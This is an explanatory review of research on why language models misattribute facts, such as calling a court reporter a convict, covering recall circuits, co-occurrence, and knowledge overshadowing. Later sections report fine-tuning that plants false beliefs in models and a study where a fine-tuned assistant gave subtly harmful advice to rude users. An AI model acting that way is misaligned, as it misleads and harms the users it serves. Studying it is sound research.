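The explanation of the Karpathy answer starts with Michael Batkin, a name Haiku had no facts about. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like that usually continue with a sport, so a model that has learned to predict text will produce one. But when a user asked Haiku in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him.

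The apology came from a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so Haiku refuses by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names add to the refusal, and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. Other features pushed towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" group outweighed them.

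When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan, the basketball player, features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known people and known answers. These general features suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their own team, Haiku apologised as it had for Batkin. Karpathy's name, however, activated several of the features for known people and answers. They were weaker than for Jordan but strong enough to hold back the refusal. The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly:

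| Question about | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthened "known" | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weakened "known" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activated "unknown name" | No refusal |
| Batson's paper | Strengthened "known" | A false answer instead of an apology |
| Karpathy's paper | Weakened "known" | Eventually a refusal |

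Most of these results fit the account, but the third does not. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, which suggests that the map leaves out part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successful cases.

If the account is right, Haiku's safeguard responds mainly to whether a name is familiar, and a familiar name can switch it off even when the model has no correct answer. A court reporter with decades of bylines would probably have a familiar name. That could help explain why a chatbot answers confidently about such a reporter, although nobody has tested this with a reporter's name.

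Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals for known and unknown names. By steering a model with these signals, they made it refuse questions about people it had facts about, or invent attributes for people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

Not every model refuses by default, though. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions. It gave 402 wrong answers and refused 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended. Answering seemed to be its default, and Kazei found no feature that marked the wrong answers as a group. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku and refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it could not answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to how developers fine-tune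 their models. Steering Qwen towards refusal made nearly all its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer.

Larger models would probably do better on a question like the one about Karpathy. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examined how well 38 models recalled scholarly references and found that recall improved with model size and with how often the training data covered the topic. It didn't measure how often a model credits a real paper to the wrong person.

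### From a name to its associations

How familiar a name is to a model helps explain why the model answers, but not which answer it gives. Most of what researchers know about why a model produces a particular answer comes from work between 2022 and 2024 on open models that are now old.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

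1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model will probably get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one layer and one position.

The researchers measure how much the restored vector raises the probability of "Seattle", and call this its indirect effect:

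IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, feed-forward layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to where the model uses it.

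In "Mara Voss was convicted of", this recall would begin at "Voss". Since attention covers only the current and earlier words, the model would retrieve associations with Voss before it had processed "was convicted of", which shows what kind of fact should come next.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how a model gets from the name to the answer. They tested GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, and found three steps.

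First, early feed-forward layers add many associations to the vector at the name's last token. The researchers translated this vector into a ranked list of words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". When they cancelled the output of early feed-forward layers in GPT-2, the share of related words among the top 50 fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

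Next, information about the relation, such as "plays the sport of", moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Attention in later layers then extracts the matching attribute from the enriched name. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the name in those layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. In GPT-2, the right answer ranked on average only about 1,000th among the words the name's vector favoured, and attention selected it and moved it to the top.

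Geva and colleagues gathered Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and counted any uncommon word in them as related, whether or not it described the subject. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok". By the same measure, "fraud" would be a related word for a reporter who covers fraud trials. The experiment shows that a name's vector accumulates associated words, but not whether the vector also records that the reporter covered fraud and did not commit it.

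### What newer models changed

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested this account in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each model. They ran a name such as "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers, gave the other layers activations from a different name such as "Bill Gates", and checked whether the model still gave Merkel's mother tongue as German.

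They confirmed that enrichment happens early: on average, the name's vector needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. But a typical fact needed several layers, not always adjacent. For about 80% of facts, the researchers also found an alternative set of layers that could produce the answer. They call the common view that particular feed-forward layers store particular facts "simplistic and misleading". However, they found the alternative sets by interfering with the model, which may not use them in ordinary operation.

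How much attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to recall also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared several families of models and found that in those based on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the feed-forward layers did. A false link between Voss and fraud could therefore be stored in different places in different models, and in more than one place in the same model, which would make it harder to remove by editing the weights.

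### Recall as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that several parts of the model each raise the scores of many words, and the right answer scores highest because more than one part raises its score. This process is cruder than Geva's account, which makes extraction sound like looking up an entry under a person's name.

The score a model gives a word before it computes probabilities is called a logit. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each part of the model adds its own amount to each logit, apart from some rescaling. The researchers measured these amounts for the feed-forward layers and for individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each look for and copy different information. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model, on 106 prompts, and found four kinds of contribution:

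| Source | What it raises | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes associated with the name, whatever the question | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the right type, whoever the subject is | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both of these | 27% |
| Feed-forward layers at the last position | Many answers of the right type | 30% |

Subject heads can "misfire". Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball". This usually does little harm, because the words "from the country of" raise the scores of country names but not of "basketball".

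In one mixed head, the words "plays the sport of" raised "games" by 1.08 and "basketball" by 1.03. The name "Michael Jordan" added 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other word. The total was 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games", so the answer didn't have to come from the name or the relation alone.

Chughtai and colleagues describe the right answer as belonging to two sets, S and R. S contains every attribute that some true fact connects with the subject, whatever the relation. R contains every attribute that the relation in question truly connects with somebody. A wrong answer can also be in both sets. For Voss, "fraud" is in S because of the trial she reported on and in R because Otto Lind was convicted of it.

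### A false conviction by addition

The following logits are invented to illustrate how this could go wrong and do not come from any model. They are scores for the next word after "Mara Voss was convicted of":

| Next word | From the name | From "was convicted of" | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fraud | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 64% |
| theft | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 17% |
| arson | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 12% |
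| journalism | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5% |
| nothing | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2% |

To get the probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each sum and divides each result by their total, taken here over just these five words. "Fraud" gets the highest probability, although "journalism" scores highest on the name alone and "theft" on the relation alone.

Changing the first column shows how role confusion differs from invention. If Voss had mainly covered arson trials, "arson" would get the extra support, and the model would say she was convicted of arson. If her name were unknown and added nothing, the model would answer "theft" based on the relation alone. That crime would be made up, much like the sport of pickleball for Michael Batkin.

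If learning that Voss is a reporter only raises the scores for "reporter" and "journalism", the score for "fraud" stays at 5.0. Something also has to lower the scores for crimes, and it has to depend on the name and the relation together, because a general penalty on crimes after "Voss" would also lower the score for "fraud" in true sentences such as "Mara Voss reported on a trial for fraud". Suppose the combination of "Voss" and "convicted of" subtracted 4 from the score for every crime and added 3 to the score for "nothing". Then "nothing" would lead with 4.5, ahead of "journalism" at 2.5 and "fraud" at 1.0.

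It would be better to stop the error before the model writes "Mara Voss was convicted of", because almost any natural continuation of that phrase names a crime. A signal about her role would have more effect just after "Mara Voss", where it could favour "reported" over "was convicted". In a chat, the model could also refuse to answer. But in Haiku, a familiar name suppresses the refusal, so the articles that link a reporter's name to fraud might also make the name familiar enough to prevent a refusal. This explanation combines findings from different models, and nobody has shown both effects in one false answer.

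Models can combine a name and a relation before the final sum. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the words "plays the sport of" but still favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Information about the player had already moved to those words, and the preference disappeared when the researchers blocked that movement. However, this mechanism raised the score of a right answer. No crime is the right answer for Voss, so the model would need to lower the scores of all crimes.

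### Do false answers follow the same route?

Geva and Chughtai studied correct recall, while Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined wrong answers too. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning it depended heavily on what the model associated with the name. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations.

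Their example of an associated error is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name often appears with Chicago, so the association is strong, but he was born in Honolulu. (The paper's matching example of a true statement is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there and studied elsewhere, so the example itself confuses two relations.)

In Llama, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were not. The associated errors depended on the same layers and positions as correct answers. Some of this similarity follows from the definition, since the researchers sorted the errors by their dependence on attention to the name. But they found the same pattern when they disturbed the vectors at the name and at the last position, a test they had not used for sorting.

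Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, rising from 1% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views to 14% for those with the most. Unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. Llama was therefore right much more often about famous subjects, but its errors about them were more likely to come from a real association.

These errors were hard to prevent and to detect. When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse in cases where it had made associated errors, it refused only 33% of new cases of that kind. After the same training on unassociated errors, it refused 82%. The best probe scored 0.69 at telling associated errors from correct answers, compared with 0.93 for unassociated errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

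This is the closest evidence so far that a role confusion error could arise through the same mechanism the model uses to recall facts correctly. But the experiment had no reporters or witnesses whom the model might mistake for the people they discussed. An answer can also depend on a name even if the two never appeared together in the training data. For example, Llama might guess a birthplace from the sound of a surname. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features associated with "entity confusion", but that label could apply equally to confusing two people with similar names and to confusing a reporter with a convict.

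A direct test would start with court reporters who, according to an open model answering from memory, were convicted of crimes they didn't commit. Researchers would find the attention heads that make the model more likely to name the crime when it sees the reporter's name, remove their contribution, and check whether the model still makes the false claim. They would also remove the same heads' contribution when asking about people who were really convicted. If the model stopped reporting those convictions too, that would suggest that it uses one mechanism for both and has no separate record of who committed the crime.

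## Fine-tuning experiments that separate co-occurrence from fact

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) studied how models' factual knowledge depends on their training text. They tested four open models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text. For each fact in a standard test, they counted the Pile documents that contained both the subject and each possible answer, and compared the counts with the models' answers.

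GPT-J, the largest of the four, often replaced the right answer with a word that appears with the subject more often. It gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19), and the owner of Bell Labs as Google (5,167) instead of Nokia (1,744). This pattern accounted for 38% of its errors. It accounted for 95% where the right answer rarely appeared with the subject, partly because almost any wrong word would then have a higher count.

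Larger models and fine-tuned ones got more facts right, but they still did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together. Kang and Choi also removed the facts whose subject and answer often appeared together from a fine-tuning set, then fine-tuned models on the rest. The models memorised the rare facts in that set but got no better at recalling other rare facts.

Counting how often two names appear together can't fully separate co-occurrence from fact. Every article that says Nokia owns Bell Labs also mentions both names, so a well-documented fact has a high count too. An experimenter has to write the training text to tell co-occurrence and fact apart.

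### Twenty countries that don't exist

Zhang and colleagues did this with facts that no model could have seen before. They made up 20 countries, gave each a capital, and gave each capital a famous animal. For example, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They then wrote the facts in two ways and fine-tuned copies of the same models on each version.

The Narrative text states each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The Referencing text conveys the same fact through a temporary clue. With cities from the set filled in, one of its templates might read:

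> Northbridge is colored in red. Greystone is colored in blue. Copperton is colored in green. Salton is colored in yellow. The capital city of Andoria is colored in green.

A reader has to match the two greens to learn that Copperton is the capital. The colours and the other three cities change between passages. The remaining two Referencing templates are multiple-choice questions about the capital, with four cities as options and the correct letter at the end.

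In the Narrative text, "Copperton" often comes right after "The capital city of Andoria is", so the model can improve its predictions just by making "Copperton" more probable after those words. In the colour passages, however, the cities come before Andoria, and the model must predict the final word, a colour that changes from passage to passage. To predict "green" reliably, the model has to link Andoria to Copperton, and then Copperton to its colour in that passage.

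Zhang and colleagues describe the Referencing text as having no statistical co-occurrence between country and capital, which is true only within a single passage, where all four cities appear equally often. Across the whole collection, Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital while the other cities vary, so a count like Kang and Choi's would still rank Copperton first. The colour passages mainly remove the benefit of producing the capital's name right after the country's.

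### The comparison ratio and the negation ratio

To see what the models had learned, the researchers calculated two ratios of probabilities:

Comparison ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t′ | r, h)

Negation ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t | ¬r, h)

Here h is the country, r is the relation "capital city", t is the right city and t′ is another city chosen at random. The bar means "given", and ¬r is the relation with "not" added.

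As an invented example, suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.90 and "Salton" 0.01 after "The capital city of Andoria is". The comparison ratio is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90, so it looks as if the model knows the capital. But if the model also gives "Copperton" 0.88 after "The capital city of Andoria is not", the negation ratio is 0.90 / 0.88, or about 1.02.

The two prompts differ only by the word "not", which reverses the meaning. A model that has learned only that "Copperton" appears with "Andoria" and "capital" answers "Copperton" to both prompts, because both contain those words. If the model has learned that Copperton is the capital, "Copperton" should be much less likely after "not". A high comparison ratio with a negation ratio near 1 is therefore a sign that the model has learned only the co-occurrence.

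Models fine-tuned on the Narrative text had this combination, even though they had seen every fact in ten wordings. In models fine-tuned on the Referencing text, both ratios were clearly above 1. A general inability to handle "not" can't explain the Narrative result, since the same pretrained models responded to "not" after training on the Referencing text.

### Questions that need more than a pair of words

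The researchers also asked the models questions. Each prompt included five solved examples, and the models had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights:

| Type of question | Example | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four animals to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% |
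| Reversed | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Someone who asked only the simple questions would conclude that both models had learned the facts equally well. The model trained on the Narrative text could produce "lion" after "Copperton", but it often failed when it had to use that fact for anything else. It even got nearly half of the reversed questions wrong, although some of the Narrative wordings already put the animal before the city. (Failure on reversed questions is known as the reversal curse.)

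The model learned something it could use from the Narrative text. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% on the two-step questions, which have 20 possible animals. The result on the indirect questions is the least impressive, because each has two possible answers and guessing would score 50%.

A bigger model, LLaMA 3 70B, did no better when fine-tuned on the Narrative text. It scored 42.5% on multiple choice and 35.0% on two-step questions, compared with 100% and 91.2% when fine-tuned on the Referencing text. Google's Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

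The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three Referencing templates are themselves multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues warn in an appendix that training on such a template makes the multiple-choice score meaningless. They also used multiple-choice scores to choose the learning rate and the number of passes through the text. The jump from 38.8% to 92.5% on two-step questions is more convincing, because no training passage contained a question that combined two facts.

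### Which layers the training changed

Fine-tuning can change the weights in every layer. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers restored the original weights one layer after another, first from the bottom of the model up and then from the top down, testing the model as they went.

After Narrative training, the simple answers depended mostly on changes in the middle layers, while the multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. After Referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. The researchers concluded that a model stores co-occurrence mainly in its middle layers and factual associations in its lower ones.

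Another of the researchers' experiments limits that conclusion. When they restricted Narrative training to the lowest third of the layers, the model still answered every simple question correctly but scored just 51.2% on multiple choice. Co-occurrence had gone into the lower layers because no others could change. The ablation therefore shows where one particular round of fine-tuning made its changes. It does not show that a link in the lower layers must be a fact, or that one in the middle layers must be mere co-occurrence. It is also not direct evidence of what pretraining stored, since the researchers removed only what fine-tuning had added.

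### Rewriting the text or resetting the layers

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is to rewrite the training text in the Referencing form. The second, which they call active forgetting, leaves the text alone and has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the ordinary text.
2. Reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to their original weights, and keep the changes in the lowest third.
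3. Fine-tune the whole model on the same text again.

The proposed explanation is that the model learns co-occurrence faster than facts, and once co-occurrence lets it predict the training text as well as possible, no prediction error remains to drive further learning. Resetting the upper layers brings back some error, so the lower layers can go on learning the facts.

They tried both remedies on real facts too. MQuAKE-T is a set of facts recently added to Wikipedia, with questions that combine several of them. For the third test, they trained the model on 1,000 ordinary Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often LLaMA 3 8B answered questions that combined facts:

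| Training | Invented countries | MQuAKE-T | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 38.8% | 61.3% | 30.9% |
| Ordinary text with active forgetting | 51.2% | 66.2% | 33.0% |
| Referencing text | 92.5% | 74.6% | Not tested |

Before this training, the model scored 27.4% on MQuAKE-T. Both remedies helped, but active forgetting added 12 points on the invented countries and only 2 on the Wikipedia articles, the text closest to what models normally learn from. Results for active forgetting on the real facts varied by less than a point between runs, so the 2-point gain is probably not noise.

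Referencing text helped more, but someone has to write it. For MQuAKE-T, the researchers already had every fact as a triple and could fill in their templates. A news archive has no such list, so a program would first have to work out from each article who did what. If it mistook the reporter for the convict, the new training text would repeat the mistake. Zhang and colleagues did not try to rewrite general text, and they studied only fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of their results applies to pretraining.

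Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment directly, but two papers from 2025 support some of its findings. *FictionalQA* trained models on invented events and found that they improved least at answering questions when trained on a structured list of facts, and learned more from varied documents. Like the original experiment, this suggests that the form of a text affects what a model learns from it, although ten varied wordings weren't enough in the Narrative text.

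Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that fine-tuned models learn to associate concepts whether or not they are causally related. In their experiments on five language models, this led to correct inferences when the concepts were causally related and false statements when they weren't. If so, the tendency that could lead a model to link a reporter to fraud also helps it make correct inferences, which would make the tendency hard to train away.

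### Referencing text for a reporter and a convict

The experiment with invented countries did not test role confusion. A Narrative passage about Andoria mentions one country and one city, so there is no second city whose attributes the model could confuse with Copperton's. For the reporter Mara Voss and the convict Otto Lind, a Referencing passage might look like this:

> Mara Voss has a green umbrella. Otto Lind has a red umbrella. Ines Carr has a blue umbrella. The person convicted of fraud has a red umbrella. The person who reported on the trial has a green umbrella.

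The colours would change in every version. Voss and Lind would appear near "fraud" equally often, and a model could predict the last word of each of the final two sentences only by linking each person to the right role.

This would be harder than the task with the capitals, where the wrong cities changed from passage to passage and only Copperton was always present. In this task, Voss is always present too, and if she covered forty trials, her name would appear beside "convicted" in forty sets of passages. Training on them could teach the model her role or strengthen the association between her name and "convicted". No published experiment has tested which of these happens.

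Such a test could use a third ratio, modelled on the other two:

Role ratio = p("fraud" | "Otto Lind was convicted of") / p("fraud" | "Mara Voss was convicted of")

A role ratio near 1 would mean that the model treats the convict and the reporter alike. Researchers could invent several hundred trials, have some reporters cover one trial and others forty, and train one copy of a model on ordinary news reports and another on Referencing passages. If the ratio were closer to 1 for reporters who covered more trials, that would be good evidence that bylines cause the error. Researchers would also need to ask ordinary questions about the reporters, because even a model with a high role ratio might call Voss a criminal when a question is worded differently.

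### Training on text that denies a claim

The Voss sentence never states that Voss committed fraud. Several recent experiments found that fine-tuning can teach a model a claim even when the training text explicitly says the claim is false.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on false claims. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents written by a language model, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents, which included news articles and textbook passages, all treated the claim as true. The claims included plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, and absurd ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

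In one version, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, they also listed which parts were false. The notices made the model less likely to assert the absurd claims after training, but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Yet the model easily recognised the notice when the researchers put one of these documents in its context and asked whether the document was trustworthy.

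The researchers did prevent the model from learning the claims by training it on conversations instead of documents, each with an instruction that the claims were false but that the model must pretend they were true. Afterwards, without the instruction, the model did not assert them. When the conversations were labelled as false but the model was not told to pretend, it still asserted the plausible claims after training. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend makes training change the model's role-playing behaviour but not its ordinary answers, but they did not examine the model's internals to test this.

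Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, got a similar result with the smaller Qwen3-8B, using documents with strongly worded notices before and after the text. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. The model treated this as false in 22% of its answers, whether it was trained with or without the notices. For 24 invented novelists, the figure was 1% in both cases. Penman suggests that the notice may have little influence because it is so short compared with the document.

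Penman's remedy, Goggles, changes the training process instead of the text. When a model trains on a document, the training program calculates a gradient, which determines how to adjust the model's weights. Goggles is a set of small networks that alters this gradient so that the model learns the document's content as fiction. After training this way on documents without any notices, the model treated the Sheeran claim as false in 94% of answers and the claims about the novelists as false in 89%.

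Someone has to decide in advance which documents Goggles should apply to. A court report is factual, so marking it as fiction would teach the model to deny that Lind was convicted. Penman also trained a version that attributed the documents to a named organisation. A version that distinguished authors from the people they write about might therefore be possible, but the paper doesn't test one.

These experiments are also relevant to corrections in the press. The articles that cleared Martin Bernklau repeated Copilot's accusations beside his name. If future models train on them, the publicity he feared could spread the slander to those models as well as to readers. The comparison is loose, though, because the experimental documents presented the claim as true at length, with a notice outside the main text, while a news article about Bernklau puts "falsely" in the same sentence as the accusation.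 The Slocum and Sheeran experiments also used thousands of documents per claim, although six short ones were enough for each of Penman's novelists.

Leaving a false claim out of later training doesn't reliably remove it either. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, then gave a Qwen model 2,048 more training updates that left out those countries. The number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In earlier tests on several families of models, training on the matching true statements suppressed the false answers. If the same holds for people as for capitals, a developer who wanted to correct a false link between a reporter and a crime might do better to add plain statements of what the reporter does than to delete the articles.

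*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on a small amount of misinformation, with each false claim labelled and paired with a correction. This may work despite the finding that labels do little, because the correction gives the model a true statement to learn in place of the false one.

### Claims that a text only reports

Court reports contain few outright denials but many attributed claims, such as what the prosecution alleges or a witness remembers. No training experiment seems to focus on these. The nearest evidence comes from documents given to models in context, not in training. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined how models answered questions about documents for journalists and found that they often dropped the attribution, so that a worry expressed by someone quoted in an article was stated as fact.

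If a model drops "prosecutors allege that" from a sentence about Lind, it still attaches the accusation to Lind, whereas role confusion attaches it to someone else, such as the reporter. Either mistake can turn an accurate report into a false accusation. A model that made both could take an allegation against a defendant who was later acquitted and present it as the reporter's proven crime. The experiments with false labels give some reason to expect that a model trained on reported claims would also lose the qualification, since "allege" is similarly short and leaves the rest of the claim intact.

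### When the assistant takes on a character's traits

A chatbot can also adopt traits from the people in its training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. All the characters were human. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes rude, and the helper stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. Each training example was a user's request for a story and the assistant's reply containing it.

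The researchers then tested the assistant in ordinary conversations about other subjects. It never gave harmful advice when the simulated user stayed polite, but when the user insulted it, it did so in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories.

A further experiment with Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, tested which characters influenced the assistant most. Half of the training stories had a helpful character who began talking about bees when told not to do something, and the other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows. The researchers also trained a version with the bees and crows swapped. In conversation, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of cases and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive character's habit more often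 than the helpful one's.

This looks a little like role confusion, because the assistant wrote the stories in training and then behaved like someone in them. It also resembles the psychology experiments in which people thought a speaker crueller for describing someone else's cruelty. But the model doesn't have to be the narrator, since the researchers found a similar preference in a model that had no chat training and learned from the stories as plain documents.

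This result is better understood as a different kind of generalisation. The stories don't mention the assistant, so it has no innocent role in them for the model to get wrong. The assistant acquired a habit, but it still identified itself as an AI and didn't claim a character's history as its own, whereas Copilot made false statements about Bernklau's past. Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain the result either, since bees and crows followed the same trigger equally often in training. The assistant's choice depended on which character it resembled, but Bernklau didn't have to resemble the defendants for Copilot to attribute their crimes to him.

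## When a frequent association hides the word that states the role

An association from training can mislead a model even when the prompt contains a word that rules out the wrong answer. Researchers asked OLMo-7B, an open model, to "Tell me some outstanding female AI scientists", and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Both are male AI scientists, so the model answered as if the word "female" were missing.

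Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. (Yuji Zhang leads this group, which is not the one that invented the countries.) If a prompt states two conditions, A and B, then A overshadows B when

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

Here y is the model's continuation, A is "AI scientists" and B is "female".

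OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each combination appears in it. They found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The zero presumably reflects the exact phrases they searched for, since the model's list also included Fei-Fei Li, who is a woman. The imbalance doesn't have to be large to cause an error. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, OLMo answered "Albert Einstein", although the counts were closer, at 11,365 and 7,265.

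### Popularity, length and size

Ordinary text can express the same fact in many ways, so it is hard to measure how often a fact appears. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models from scratch on statements built from random tokens. They illustrate the design with two phrases, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Both contain "Happy", and the middle word determines the ending. If the training text contains many statements of the first type and few of the second, a model may combine the two and complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", even though every training statement is true.

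The researchers measured this with a relative error rate, R = HR / RR. HR is how often the model gives the frequent answer to the rare prompt ("Year" after "Happy Groundhog"), and RR is how often it gives that answer to the frequent prompt, where it is right. They varied one of three quantities at a time:

| Variable | Definition | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Relative popularity, P | Number of frequent statements divided by number of rare ones | 2 to 100 |
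| Relative length, L | Tokens in the shared and distinctive parts together, divided by tokens in the distinctive part | 1 to 100 |
| Model size, S | Number of weights | 160 million to 13 billion |

The example for length is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". The distinctive part, "singer", is one token and the rest of the prompt is six tokens, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7.

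In each case, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the variable:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set how steep each line is, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which each line reaches zero. Because of the logarithm, going from 2 to 20 frequent statements per rare one raises the error rate as much as going from 10 to 100.

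The group's 2024 fine-tuning results provide numbers to try this on. In one task, the models learned where invented events took place, with one location far more common than another. These are the relative error rates for Llama-2-7B, next to a line drawn through the first and last results:

| P | Measured R | R on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 25 | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 67.4% |
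| 100 | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The rate rises by 23.2 points when P grows tenfold, so α is 23.2 points with base-10 logarithms. Each doubling of P adds about 7 points. For P = 25, the line gives 51.2 + 23.2 × log(25/10), or 60.4%, which is one point above the measured rate.

The formula fits other models less well. GPT-J's rates on the same task were 28.8%, 40.2%, 52.4% and 76.0%, and a line through its first and last results overestimates the rate at P = 50 by more than 9 percentage points. The formula must also fail at large values of P, since Llama's line would pass 100% at a P of about 1,300.

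In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues used the lines from the random-token experiments to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. These predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%. If the true rate were 50%, an error of that size would mean predicting 46% or 54%.

They explain the effect as overgeneralisation, in which a model learns the frequent pattern so well that it applies it where it doesn't belong. They show mathematically that an upper bound on the model's error for the *frequent* statements falls as P and L grow. This does not directly bound the error on the rare statements, so the evidence for the link to overshadowing is still mainly experimental.

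### Predictions for Voss and Lind

Suppose a prompt contains "Mara Voss reported on the fraud trial." The rare condition is "reported on", and the frequent one is Voss's name near "fraud". If the frequent condition overshadows the rare one, the model continues as if the prompt contained only her name and the crime, and may write that Voss was convicted.

Three predictions follow, none of which anyone seems to have tested on reporters:

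- **Popularity:** The error should become more common as the number of fraud articles under Voss's name grows relative to the number of texts that state her role.
- **Length:** The error should be more common when the role takes up less of the text. Counting words as tokens, L is 7 / 2 = 3.5 for the sentence about Voss. In a 200-word article that states her role only in the words "reported on", L is 100.
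- **Size:** A larger model trained on the same text should make the error more often. This is the most doubtful of the three.

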